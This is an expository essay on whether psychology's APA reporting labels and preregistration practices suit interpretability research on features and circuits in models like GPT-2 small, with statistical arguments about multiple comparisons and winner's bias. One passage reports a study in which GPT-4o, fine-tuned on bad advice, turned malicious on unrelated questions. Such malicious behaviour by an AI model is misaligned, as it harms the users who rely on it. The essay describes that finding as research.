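# Whether psychology's labels for planned and exploratory hypotheses suit interpretability findings

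## How findings about a model's internals are made

In its reporting standards, the American Psychological Association asks authors to separate the hypotheses they planned from those they reached by exploring the data. Could researchers who study the insides of neural networks label their findings the same way, and would readers learn anything from the labels?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network does by examining its parts. Much of the field's foundational work uses GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but it can run on a laptop, and newcomers can compare their results with those of many earlier papers.

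### Activations, features and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. The intermediate numbers it computes along the way are called activations. GPT-2 small, for instance, keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP read from the residual stream and add their results back to it.

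A single activation value seldom matches a concept people have a word for. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions or learned units in the activations that they can match to a concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to represent the activations using a few features from a large dictionary. One widely used dictionary for GPT-2 small, which Joseph Bloom released in 2024, turns the 768 numbers at a given layer into 24,576 possible features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a watermelon feature that is active on a line about the price of Densuke watermelons, another about Oklahoma's state vegetable (the watermelon), and other mentions of the fruit.

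A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known one is in GPT-2 small. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a much higher probability to Mary than to John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that John occurs twice, others shift attention away from John, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) and has become the field's standard example.

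Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it, for example by ablation, which removes its activation. The crudest way is to set the activation to zero, but later components may rely on its usual value, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head is passing on a name but removes which name it is. When they ablated the heads that copy the name to the output, other heads that don't normally copy it began to do so. A component can therefore seem dispensable under ablation even though the intact model relies on it.

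Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs this takes. The first uses the original sentence. The second uses an altered sentence that lacks the cue, such as one with three random names, so that none occurs twice. The third uses the original sentence again, but with one component's activation copied in from the altered run. If the model's preference for Mary over John shrinks in the third run, the component was contributing to it. Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the output in this way and found that three heads, all in late layers, caused a large drop in that preference. Researchers can also copy an activation from the original run into the altered one to see whether it alone restores the behaviour.

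### From a ranked list to a feature label

One common way to make a finding starts with two sets of prompts. The researcher records how active every feature is on each set, ranks the features by how well they separate the two, reads the texts that most activate the top features, and writes a label for each feature. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses this method to study what differs inside GPT-2 small when it gets an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence wrong. It also reports the stages that gave disappointing results.

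The model, the layer, the dictionary and the prompts all have to be in place before there is anything to record. Moghadasi and Ghaderi took layer 8 and Bloom's dictionary, partly because earlier work had located the name-copying heads in later layers and partly because that layer's features already had thorough descriptions. So even this choice, made before they saw their own activations, drew on what others had seen in the same model. A program then filled four sentence templates with names, places and one of eight objects to make 300 prompts. GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong, which gave the two sets. (Its 79.7% looks poor beside the 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' paper, but they counted a success whenever the model rated the right name above the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model to actually produce the right name.)

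Some choices can be either planned or exploratory. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt and measured separation with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. A researcher could also settle on the same procedure after trying several averaging rules.

Feature 17,491 ranked first, with a d of 2.93 and an average activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked it up on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features with machine-written descriptions, where it was described as "cryptographic keys". One of the eight objects in their templates was "the keys", and GPT-2 small had failed on 42 of the 45 prompts containing it but only 19 of the other 255. They had not designed the prompts to show this. Their first explanation was that the model has a direction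 for cryptographic keys, that the word "keys" activates it by accident, and that this disrupts its choice of the right name. The Neuronpedia description predated the study, but they chose which feature to look up, and came up with the causal explanation, only after collecting the activations.

Then they tested whether feature 17,491 caused the failures. If it did, removing it should have raised accuracy on the 45 keys prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They also generated new prompts with four other random seeds. GPT-2 small still failed between 75% and 93% of the keys prompts, but a different feature ranked first with each seed. The model does have trouble with the word "keys", but the results don't support the explanation that this one feature causes it. They are compatible with a mechanism spread over several features or located in an earlier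 layer.

Researchers can create the two sets of texts they compare. For *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked three small chat models introspective questions and practical ones (about tomato soup and flat tyres, for example), then sorted the answers by vocabulary. For one model, ten words passed their frequency test as markers of the philosophical register. They kept eight and dropped "nature" and "universe" as too generic. They made that judgement after the model's answers but before the activations, so anyone classifying choices as before or after the data must specify which data. They then ranked between 16,000 and 65,000 features, depending on the model, by how much more active each was on the philosophical answers than on the rest. They kept the top 50 and based their labels on the texts that activated these features most.

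In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared two models instead of two sets of prompts. They had trained GPT-4o on bad advice, found that it turned malicious on unrelated questions, and wanted to know what had changed inside. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one, adding the feature's direction to the activations and watching what the model wrote, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They read the top examples and named the leading feature "toxic persona" only after this step. Because they intervened before choosing a label, they were in a better position than Moghadasi and Ghaderi were when writing their first explanation. However, the intervention was still part of the selection, and it used the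 same evaluation questions as the ranking.

Another language model often writes a feature's label. In the standard pipeline, as Tian and colleagues describe it, one model reads the activating texts and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active on new text. Even good top examples can mislead, because they show only where a feature is active. Tian and colleagues generated new texts that resembled each feature's top examples. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Most responded to many more, so the problem affects a minority of labels, but a reader could not tell which ones from the top examples.

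### From a pruned graph to a circuit

The other common method treats the model as a graph, whose nodes are components and whose connections carry information between them, and then prunes it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections among the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and output of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues worked backwards through the heads by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC.

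Before running ACDC, the researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, a matching set of altered prompts, and a metric. One of Conmy and colleagues' test cases was the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The researcher also decides how finely to divide the model (into whole heads or single neurons, for example) and sets a threshold, τ. ACDC works backwards from the output, one connection at a time. It replaces the value passed along the connection with the value from the altered prompt and measures how much further the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. If the increase is below τ, ACDC removes the connection; otherwise it restores it. For the war sentence, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

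At the cutting stage, the algorithm uses the activations to make thousands of decisions without anyone looking. It produces a diagram with no explanation, and the researcher then works out what the surviving parts do. In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found three influential heads by patching, then looked at where the heads directed their attention. On average, 59% of it went to the correct name. From this pattern they hypothesized that the heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. After forming this hypothesis, they devised a separate test of copying across many names. All three heads passed it more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

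Newer methods compute the search differently but keep the steps in the same order. Testing connections one at a time takes a pass through the model for each, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains how edge attribution patching avoids this. The method multiplies the change in a component's activation between the original and the altered prompt by the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric responds to small changes at the receiving end. This gives an approximate patching effect for every connection at once. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists the steps as scoring the connections, ranking them by the size of the score, dropping those below a threshold and, "optionally", checking the rest with real interventions, without which the circuit rests only on estimates.

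Researchers have other settings to choose besides the threshold. Mahale lists the scoring objective, the kind of ablation, the way of altering the prompts, the metric, the size of the circuit, the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the level of detail in the final description, and finds several published options for most of them. Researchers could in principle make all of these choices before the run, but they rarely do just one run. Conmy and colleagues describe researchers repeating the whole sequence with slightly different prompts or a different level of detail until the explanation satisfies them. A setting chosen before the last run may well depend on the results of the previous one. Makou and colleagues, drawing on an earlier survey of the field's open problems, add that papers on hand-built circuits rarely describe this repetition explicitly, and instead present only the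 final interpretation.

### Held-out data, null comparisons and multiple comparisons

Researchers form a claim from discovery data and test it on held-out data, which they leave unseen until the test. The package *CircuitKIT* (2026) was validated on one built-in task, indirect object identification (IOI), with 256 examples for finding the circuit and 256 for evaluating it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for features that govern whether a verb is singular or plural, also changes the sentence templates and words between its selection, validation, test and confirmation sets. This stricter separation could expose a feature that is tied to one phrasing and would pass a test on similarly worded examples.

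A null comparison repeats the analysis in a case where the researcher knows the claimed mechanism is absent, to see how good the result looks anyway. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mentions random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen built a null comparison by randomly assigning their samples to groups 200 times and recording, each time, the largest difference in any feature between two groups.

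The multiple-comparisons problem is that running more tests produces more striking results by luck. Statistical corrections address this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied a strict one, the Holm correction, across all 24,576 features, and 146 passed, including feature 17,491. Its link with failure was not due to luck, since it responds to the word "keys" and GPT-2 small has trouble with that word. But no correction for luck could have shown that removing the feature would leave the failures in place.

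## What the APA standards ask authors to separate

The American Psychological Association (APA) published its first Journal Article Reporting Standards in 2008. They set out what a paper should contain so that readers can assess its claims and other researchers can repeat the work. A working group later revised the part on quantitative research (JARS-Quant). *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Quantitative Research in Psychology* (Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) presented the revision, which was the first version to divide hypotheses, analyses and conclusions into primary, secondary and exploratory ones.

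The standards are a set of tables. A master table applies to every study that reports new data, and other tables add items for particular designs, such as clinical trials, or particular statistical methods. The three groups come from the master table, which follows the order of a psychology paper.

### The three groups in a paper

Suppose some psychologists want to know whether a nap after studying helps people remember a list of words. They also expect the nap to improve mood, though they care less about that. In their results, they notice that the nap helped older participants more than younger ones, which they hadn't thought about beforehand.

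Under the APA standards, authors should state their "primary and secondary hypotheses; other planned analyses" in the introduction. In a study of how a nap affects memory and mood, the primary hypothesis might be about memory and the secondary one about mood. If the researchers also planned to check whether the length of the nap mattered, without predicting an answer, that would be one of the other planned analyses. Authors should also explain what theory or other reasoning led them to their hypotheses, and how the hypotheses relate to the design of the study.

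In the method section, authors should describe their analytic strategy and their "protection against experiment-wise error" for primary, secondary and exploratory hypotheses. An experiment-wise error is at least one false positive among a study's tests. The psychologists might apply a statistical correction across the memory and mood tests, and say that they did not correct any tests they added afterwards. Authors should also define all their measures, including any they collected but left out of the paper.

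The results section should report every inferential test, with exact p-values for significance tests, and should clearly separate the three groups of hypotheses. If psychologists ran further analyses, they should say which ones they had planned, but they can describe the further analyses in less detail than the primary ones.

In the discussion, authors should say whether the results support each primary and secondary hypothesis. They should also discuss what their exploratory analyses imply, including "error rates that may be uncontrolled". They can present the age difference as interesting, but should warn readers that the risk of finding such a difference by luck may be uncontrolled. Their interpretation should also account for the total number of tests and how far the tests overlap.

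### How the labels help readers judge chance

Appelbaum and colleagues justify the three labels by saying they help readers see how chance might have influenced a study's significance tests and estimates of effect size.

With the usual 5% threshold, a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out positive one time in 20. If researchers run 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The risk is still 5% for a single test they named as primary in advance, but it is 64% if they chose the best-looking result afterwards, even though the p-value in the paper may be the same. In a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, a 5% threshold would let through about 1,200 features even if none of them had anything to do with the behaviour, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi needed a strict correction.

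Estimates of effect size have a similar problem. When researchers report the largest of many estimates, luck has usually helped make it the largest, and repeating the study will tend to give a smaller one.

From the word "exploratory", a reader learns that the risk may be above 5% but not how far above, because that depends on the number of tests. Authors can report that number only if they kept count. Appelbaum and colleagues similarly note that researchers can't report why participants dropped out of a study if they never recorded the reasons. They therefore advise authors to know the standards when they plan a study, not just when they write it up. An interpretability researcher who tries six prompt sets and deletes five would likewise have no record of those five to report.

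### What counts as exploratory

Appelbaum and colleagues don't define "exploratory" or use the word "preplanned", but they imply that primary and secondary hypotheses come before the results. The phrase "other planned analyses" suggests that authors planned these hypotheses too, and the discussion items about them are under the heading "Support of original hypotheses". It is reasonable to conclude that APA wants authors to separate planned hypotheses from exploratory ones, although this isn't quite explicit in the master table.

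The items for the introduction don't include exploratory hypotheses. These first appear in the items for the method section, where authors should describe a strategy for analysing them. This could mean that authors can plan exploratory work in advance, or only that they should describe what they ended up doing, since they usually write the paper after the study.

The three labels also mix two questions. "Primary" and "secondary" rank hypotheses by importance, while "exploratory" seems to describe when or how they arose. A hypothesis that arose late can still be the most important one in the paper. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation of the "keys" failures was central to their study, but they proposed it only after collecting the activations. Neither "exploratory" nor "primary" would convey both its timing and its importance. Authors could state the two facts separately,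 but the master table uses "planned" and "not planned" only for further analyses.

APA's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020), a later edition of the master table, keeps the three groups and still doesn't define them. APA's *Preregistration*, a chapter in a guide to open science for its journals, is clearer. Its checklist for preregistered studies includes a question on whether the authors marked all unplanned analyses as exploratory. This makes every unplanned analysis exploratory, but it doesn't settle whether a planned analysis can be exploratory too.

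Appelbaum and colleagues are more explicit about timing elsewhere in the 2018 standards. Researchers should decide how they will exclude or transform data before they analyse it. If they change the data later, they should say so, explain why, and describe the results with and without the change. Researchers reporting a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, should indicate which hypotheses they specified in advance. They should also describe their literature search well enough for others to repeat it, and report how many papers they found, how many they kept and why they excluded the rest.

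The items for structural equation modelling are especially relevant to circuits. A structural equation model is a network of variables joined by arrows, with an estimated strength for each arrow. Researchers often add or remove arrows until the model fits their data. Appelbaum and colleagues want them to report whether they specified the final model before or after "fitting other models or otherwise examining the data". If they changed the model, they should describe how they searched for changes, list the changes, and give a theoretical reason for them. They should also explain why they prefer their model to others that fit the same data equally well. Pruning a language model's connections to find a circuit is more like adding and removing arrows than like the nap experiment, and researchers who do it would probably get more use from these items than from the three labels.

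### Preregistration and HARKing

Preregistration is meant to let readers check whether a hypothesis came before the results. APA defines it as planning a study and then making the plan available in a read-only, time-stamped repository. The plan may cover hypotheses, design and analysis. Researchers can also preregister a new analysis of existing data.

Preregistration makes it harder to pass off a late hypothesis as an early one. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARKing* (1998) defines it as presenting a post hoc hypothesis, meaning one "based on or informed by one's results", as if it were a priori. Despite the name, forming a hypothesis after seeing the results isn't HARKing unless researchers pretend that it came first. Kerr reported survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing were common and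 that researchers widely disapproved of them. He suspected that the practice did more harm than good, but conceded that the question was complex and needed research.

Rubin quotes another version of Kerr's definition, in which the post hoc hypothesis appears "in the introduction of a research report". The psychologists in the nap study would be HARKing if they rewrote their introduction to predict the age difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi were not HARKing, because they reported the order in which things happened. The hand-built circuit papers that Makou and colleagues describe are harder to classify, because a paper that presents only its final interpretation may never claim that the interpretation came first, but a reader could easily assume it did.

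APA and the British and German psychological societies have produced a joint form for preregistering quantitative studies, called PRP-QUANT. In *A Template for Preregistration of Quantitative Research in Psychology* (2022), Bosnjak, Fiebach and colleagues explain that they organized it like JARS-Quant so that reviewers can compare the plan with the finished paper. The form has a field for hypotheses, numbered H1, H2 and so on, and an optional field for planned exploratory questions, numbered E1, E2 and so on. Unlike the master table, the form puts the exploratory questions in the introduction.

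The template therefore allows for planned exploration. A researcher could register the question "Which of these 24,576 features best separates failures from successes?" as E1, without predicting which feature will rank first. The researcher would come up with any explanation of that feature later, and would have to mark it in the paper as "unregistered" or "exploratory". So "exploratory" can describe both a planned search and an idea that someone had afterwards. To tell them apart, a reader has to look for an E number in the plan.

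Researchers also have to say whether their data already exist, how well they know the data, and whether anyone has published them. This would matter a lot in interpretability, because a plan made before new activations are collected may still draw on earlier results from the same model, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's choice of layer did.

Bosnjak and colleagues don't expect researchers to follow their plans exactly, and APA describes deviations as typical. Authors should list the changes, report every analysis they planned and label any they added. Bosnjak and colleagues say reviewers readily think of extra analyses and changes to the design, but often forget to look for planned analyses that are missing from the paper.

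### What APA journals require

APA recommends, but does not require, that authors sort their hypotheses into three groups. The title of the master table describes its contents as information "recommended for inclusion", and authors should select the items that apply to their study. Appelbaum and colleagues let others decide whether to use the tables as a formal checklist or just for reference.

APA does require a short subsection of the method section called "Transparency and Openness", according to its *Transparency and Openness Statements*, another chapter of the open-science guide. In this subsection, authors disclose whether their data, code and materials are available, how they cite any that came from elsewhere, and which reporting standards they followed. They also disclose whether they preregistered the study design and whether they preregistered the analysis plan.

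Authors can satisfy this rule without preregistering anything. The guide's sample statement ends with "This study's design and its analysis were not pre-registered." The subsection also does not have to identify individual findings as primary, secondary or exploratory. The checklist question about marking unplanned analyses is for editors and reviewers of preregistered studies.

The subsection follows the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, model policies for journals that first appeared in 2015. A journal can adopt them at different levels. In Bosnjak and colleagues' summary of the preregistration levels, authors at level 1 state whether they preregistered the work and provide a link if they did. At level 2, the journal or its reviewers also check that the authors followed the plan and reported any changes. At level 3, authors must preregister confirmatory research, which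 tests hypotheses specified in advance.

The requirement may not cover every APA journal. APA describes the guide as a draft, and *Opening the world of psychology*, a promotional page for APA's journals, reports that just over 30% of them have adopted the TOP Guidelines. Authors would need to check their journal's policy.

### Why the 2025 guidelines dropped "preregistration"

The TOP Guidelines have since stopped treating preregistration as a single practice. In *TOP 2025*, Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026) explain that the word had combined registering a study in a public register, sharing a protocol that describes its methods, and sharing an analysis plan. They add that it also implied researchers had done these things before some event, without specifying which one.

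This caused practical problems. In *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs Could Improve Implementation of Open Science*, Mayo-Wilson, Grant and colleagues report that people had used "preregistration" for different documents created at different times, sometimes without registering the study at all. Raters also could not reliably judge whether the old guidelines were being followed. Some of the people behind the change had worked on the earlier documents. Evan Mayo-Wilson had been in the 2018 working group, and David Mellor, an author of *TOP 2025*, had helped write the joint template.

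Under the new guidelines, researchers state whether they registered the study and, if so, where and when. They do the same for the protocol and the analysis plan. A journal or funder can require them to make these documents public and cite them. It can also require someone independent to certify that the documents are complete and that the researchers shared them at an appropriate time.

The certifier judges the timing of a registration by comparing its date with the important events in the study. Grant and colleagues give as examples the enrolment of the first participant in a clinical trial and the point at which researchers using existing data gained access to it.

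Dates can show differences between plans that are all labeled "preregistered." For example, two researchers could each deposit a plan to ablate feature 17,491, one before recording any activations, because an earlier paper mentioned the feature, and the other after ranking all 24,576 features and finding this one at the top. Both could honestly describe the ablation as preregistered. If they report when they made their plans relative to both the ranking and the ablation, a reader can see that the second researcher's plan came too late to make the ranking a planned test, though it may still have come before the ablation.

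Labels are useful even with good dates, because a paper may contain claims that weren't in its plan, and someone has to compare the two documents claim by claim to find them. Grant and colleagues' guidelines include such a check, in which an independent person can compare the registration, protocol and analysis plan with the final report to see whether the authors left out results they didn't like.

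It is harder to choose which event a plan must precede when the study is of a neural network. GPT-2 small has no first participant to enrol, and its weights have been public since 2019, so almost any plan now comes after the researcher could have had access to the model. The first recording of activations on a particular set of prompts is a better candidate, but a researcher can record them on a laptop without telling anyone. An outsider could confirm the date of a plan but would usually have to take the researcher's word that they hadn't already looked at the activations. Psychologists also lack agreed guidelines for certification, which a project supported by FORRT, an open-research community, is still trying to develop.

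Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the original TOP Guidelines came mainly from social and behavioural scientists, who were worried about the misuse of significance tests and selective reporting. They let experts in each discipline decide which parts apply. Appelbaum and colleagues wrote for the social, behavioural and educational sciences, and hoped that their standards would also work in fields that draw on those sciences, such as medicine and law. Interpretability is further from these sciences than medicine and law are, so its researchers would have to decide for themselves which events to record dates for and which claims to label.

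## The case for labelling interpretability claims as planned or exploratory

Suppose two researchers each report that a feature is more active on legal texts than on other texts, with a z-score of 4. A z-score is a result's distance from zero in units of its typical chance variation, and 4 would normally count as strong evidence. The first researcher chose the feature before recording any activations, because an earlier paper had described it. The second ranked all 16,384 features in a dictionary and reported the highest-scoring one. If none of the features is related to legal texts, the first researcher had about one chance in 30,000 of getting a score that high, while the second had about a 40% chance of finding at least one such score.

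A claim is planned if the researcher fixed the hypothesis, the test and the decision rule before seeing the relevant results. It is exploratory if the researcher formed it after seeing the results that support it. The case for labels is that readers should believe planned claims more than exploratory ones, but can't tell which is which by looking at the score, the p-value or a plot of the activations.

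The first researcher's odds also depend on having tested nothing else. In *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) point out that a plan to test hypothesis A in a certain way doesn't stop a researcher from also testing hypothesis B. They therefore want plans to include the word "only".

### What luck produces in a search of 16,384 features

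If none of the 16,384 features is related to the label, and the features are independent, each z-score is a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0. About 819 features would then pass a threshold of p < 0.05 by chance, and about 16 would pass even p < 0.001. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, similarly warns that a researcher who searches 32,000 features for sentiment might find hundreds that seem to track it, most of them false positives.

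The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.5. With that threshold, the chance of even one false positive in the whole search is at most 5%.

Among 16,384 unrelated features, the largest z-score averages about 4. Any one of them has a 0.0000317 chance of scoring 4 or higher, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0000317)¹⁶³⁸⁴, or about 40%. Smaller searches have the same problem to a lesser degree. *The reliability of a nutritional meta-analysis study* (2017) gives the average largest value as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.31 for 60.

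If the researcher tests the winning feature again on fresh prompts, its expected z-score is 0, because it came first through chance variation in the original prompts that the fresh ones don't share. It would have a 5% chance of passing p < 0.05 the second time. If the researcher retested all 819 features that passed at first, about 41 would pass again. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) proves a more general result: new data remove the bias from selection, provided that the researcher doesn't keep reusing them to choose again.

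If the researcher doubles the number of prompts and analyses old and new together, the winner's expected score falls only from 4 to 4/√2, or about 2.8. That is still p ≈ 0.002, due entirely to the original luck. A researcher who chose a feature by search therefore has to test the new data separately. The blog post *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, by a psychologist who moved into interpretability, argues that interpretability researchers have little reason to fish for significant p-values, because data are usually easy to get and anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 can collect more. That is reasonable for a hypothesis chosen in advance, but pooling the data doesn't correct for a search.

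The new data must also be independent of the old. The same post describes a simple classifier that used only the model's activations to identify which of 50 responses a token came from. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a researcher who put some tokens from a response in the discovery data and others in the held-out data would be testing the claim on near-copies of the discovery data.

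Repeating the whole search can also be misleading. In a new search of 16,384 unrelated features, the top score would again be about 4, but the chance of the same feature coming first is one in 16,384. Biau gives a similar example with 2,981 candidate estimates, a true value of 0 and samples of 100. The winning estimate averages 0.354 and varies by only 0.033 between repetitions, while an estimate chosen in advance varies by 0.100 around the correct value. Two laboratories could therefore report almost the same number and seem to have replicated each other, when both numbers are wrong and come from different features.

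Moghadasi and Ghaderi also got a different top feature with each random seed, but luck is a poor explanation for their result. If the scores behaved like independent draws, the best of 24,576 unrelated features would have a Cohen's d of only about 0.6 at their sample size, and their original top feature had 2.93. Readers can compare a result with this kind of estimate, and sometimes the result is far too large for the search to explain.

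The bias doesn't depend on whether the researcher planned the search. Biau's selection rule can be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the winner's score will still be too high. A claim about the top feature is therefore exploratory even if the researcher registered the search.

### When features are correlated

Real features aren't independent. For example, several may be active on the same word, so a chance excess of that word in one set of prompts would raise all their scores. Biau shows that the size of the bias depends on how many candidates can be distinguished in the data, rather than on the total number of candidates.

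Suppose the 16,384 features are really 1,024 groups of 16 exact copies. The largest z-score then averages about 3.2 instead of 4, because there are only 1,024 independent scores. The Bonferroni correction still works, but it is stricter than necessary. An average of 819 features still pass p < 0.05, but they pass in groups of 16, so the standard deviation of that number between searches is about 112, compared with 28 for independent features. Real dictionaries presumably fall between independent features and exact copies. In all these cases, an unrelated feature's expected score on fresh data is 0.

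Correlation can also produce more false positives in a particular search than the theory predicts. Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) discusses this problem in studies that compare the activity of thousands of genes. When the z-scores are correlated, the scores for unrelated genes can spread more widely or more narrowly than the standard bell curve. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) adds that they can also shift to one side. A researcher could therefore find far more than 819 features below p = 0.05 and take the excess as a sign that some are real.

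Scoring every candidate on the same data often makes the winning score less inflated. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight ways of running one language model on a question-answering benchmark. When all eight were scored on the same 64 questions, the winner's reported accuracy was still on average 3.1 percentage points above the best true accuracy. When each was scored on its own eight questions, the gap was 18.9 points, partly because eight questions are so few. A feature search resembles the first design, since it scores every feature on the same prompts. But chance errors are probably less correlated across thousands of features than across eight versions of one model, so sharing the prompts may reduce the inflation less.

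### Vaccaro's argument from cheap experiments

The arithmetic so far covers one search, with one set of prompts and one way of scoring features, but researchers can also change the prompts and the scoring. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vaccaro (2026) argues that this freedom is a reason to preregister. The paper is about behavioural experiments, in which researchers treat language models as participants and study how they respond to situations such as economic games or moral dilemmas.

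Vaccaro's argument rests on two features of language-model experiments: researchers have many defensible choices of design and analysis, and they can try them quickly and cheaply. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can change the model, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the treatment of refusals and the measure of success. A paper may report one combination of these choices without mentioning the others. Psychologists also have many defensible choices, but recruiting people is too slow and expensive for them to try them all. Researchers who run standard machine-learning benchmarks can repeat them cheaply, but the fixed test sets and metrics leave them less to vary.

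To show how much a researcher's choices could matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The simulation combined nine language models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and positive when the estimate moves towards the anchor. Human experiments typically give 0.3 to 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could have chosen specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or an effect in the opposite direction.

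Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The range probably overstates the problem of arbitrary choices, because some of the specifications test different things. If one model is prone to anchoring and another isn't, that difference is a finding. The outlier rule is a better example of a choice that shouldn't decide the conclusion. The simulation also can't show how often researchers pick the specification they like best.

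Vaccaro's preregistration template has a field for pilot history, where researchers state how many prompt versions they explored, which models they tested during development, and whether early results influenced the final hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of someone who tries 15 prompts before registering one. This may be legitimate, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected answer, so readers should know about the piloting.

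In another field, researchers use a template to declare which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory. For each confirmatory analysis, they specify the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. If they plan to check a result across several prompts or models, they list all of those beforehand and report the results for each. The template allows exploratory work as long as researchers label it.

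Vaccaro doesn't discuss features or circuits, so applying the argument to a model's internals is an inference. It seems fairly safe as far as cost and flexibility are concerned, because small models cost almost nothing to run and Mahale's list of choices in circuit discovery is much like Vaccaro's list for behavioural experiments. A feature search also examines thousands of candidates in every run, so each new prompt set or scoring rule gives the researcher thousands of new chances to get a positive result by luck.

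The pilot-history field would fit interpretability well. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes two unsuccessful ways of ranking autoencoder features. Ranking by how often a feature was active produced features whose top token was always "the". Ranking by how selective a feature was for one token produced features for words so rare that there were too few examples to intervene on. Abandoning both rules was sensible, but if a paper mentioned only the final rule, readers would not know that the researchers had first looked at the output of the others.

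The comparison with psychology is weaker in one respect, because interpretability researchers have other ways to guard against chance results. Vaccaro says that behavioural experiments often have no equivalent of a held-out test set, which makes planning more important. Interpretability researchers can usually generate more prompts and hold them out, and they can also intervene on the feature. Readers still need to know whether the researchers used these checks before or after settling on the claim.

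The template also asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, which outsiders can't easily check when a model's weights are public. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) address a similar problem in research that uses language models to label data. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, they propose preregistering the analysis for the next model. Few people outside the developer could have seen the activations of an unreleased model. However, the new model would need a new dictionary, so a researcher could plan a claim such as "some feature in the middle layers will respond to legal texts" but not one about feature 17,491.

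### If nearly every claim is exploratory

Interpretability researchers usually find features and circuits by searching, so if they labelled their claims honestly, they might mark almost all of them "exploratory". Readers would then learn very little from the label.

Something like this seems to happen in a neighbouring field. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) survey 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published studies of statistical methods are essentially exploratory, even if some look confirmatory. They didn't survey interpretability papers, but it would be surprising if a field that relies on searching did much better.

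The objection is strongest against labelling whole papers, but individual claims vary more. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about the Name Mover Heads was exploratory, but the heads could have failed the separate copying test that followed. If the researchers decided beforehand what would count as passing, that test could be labelled "planned", and readers would know which part of the argument had faced a test.

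Some researchers already make such distinctions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives each of its analyses a status, such as preregistered, exploratory or pilot. *Not One Belief* (2026) labels almost everything exploratory except its two original preregistered hypotheses, both of which failed. Even though nearly all of its labels are the same, readers can learn from them that the researchers hadn't predicted the main findings.

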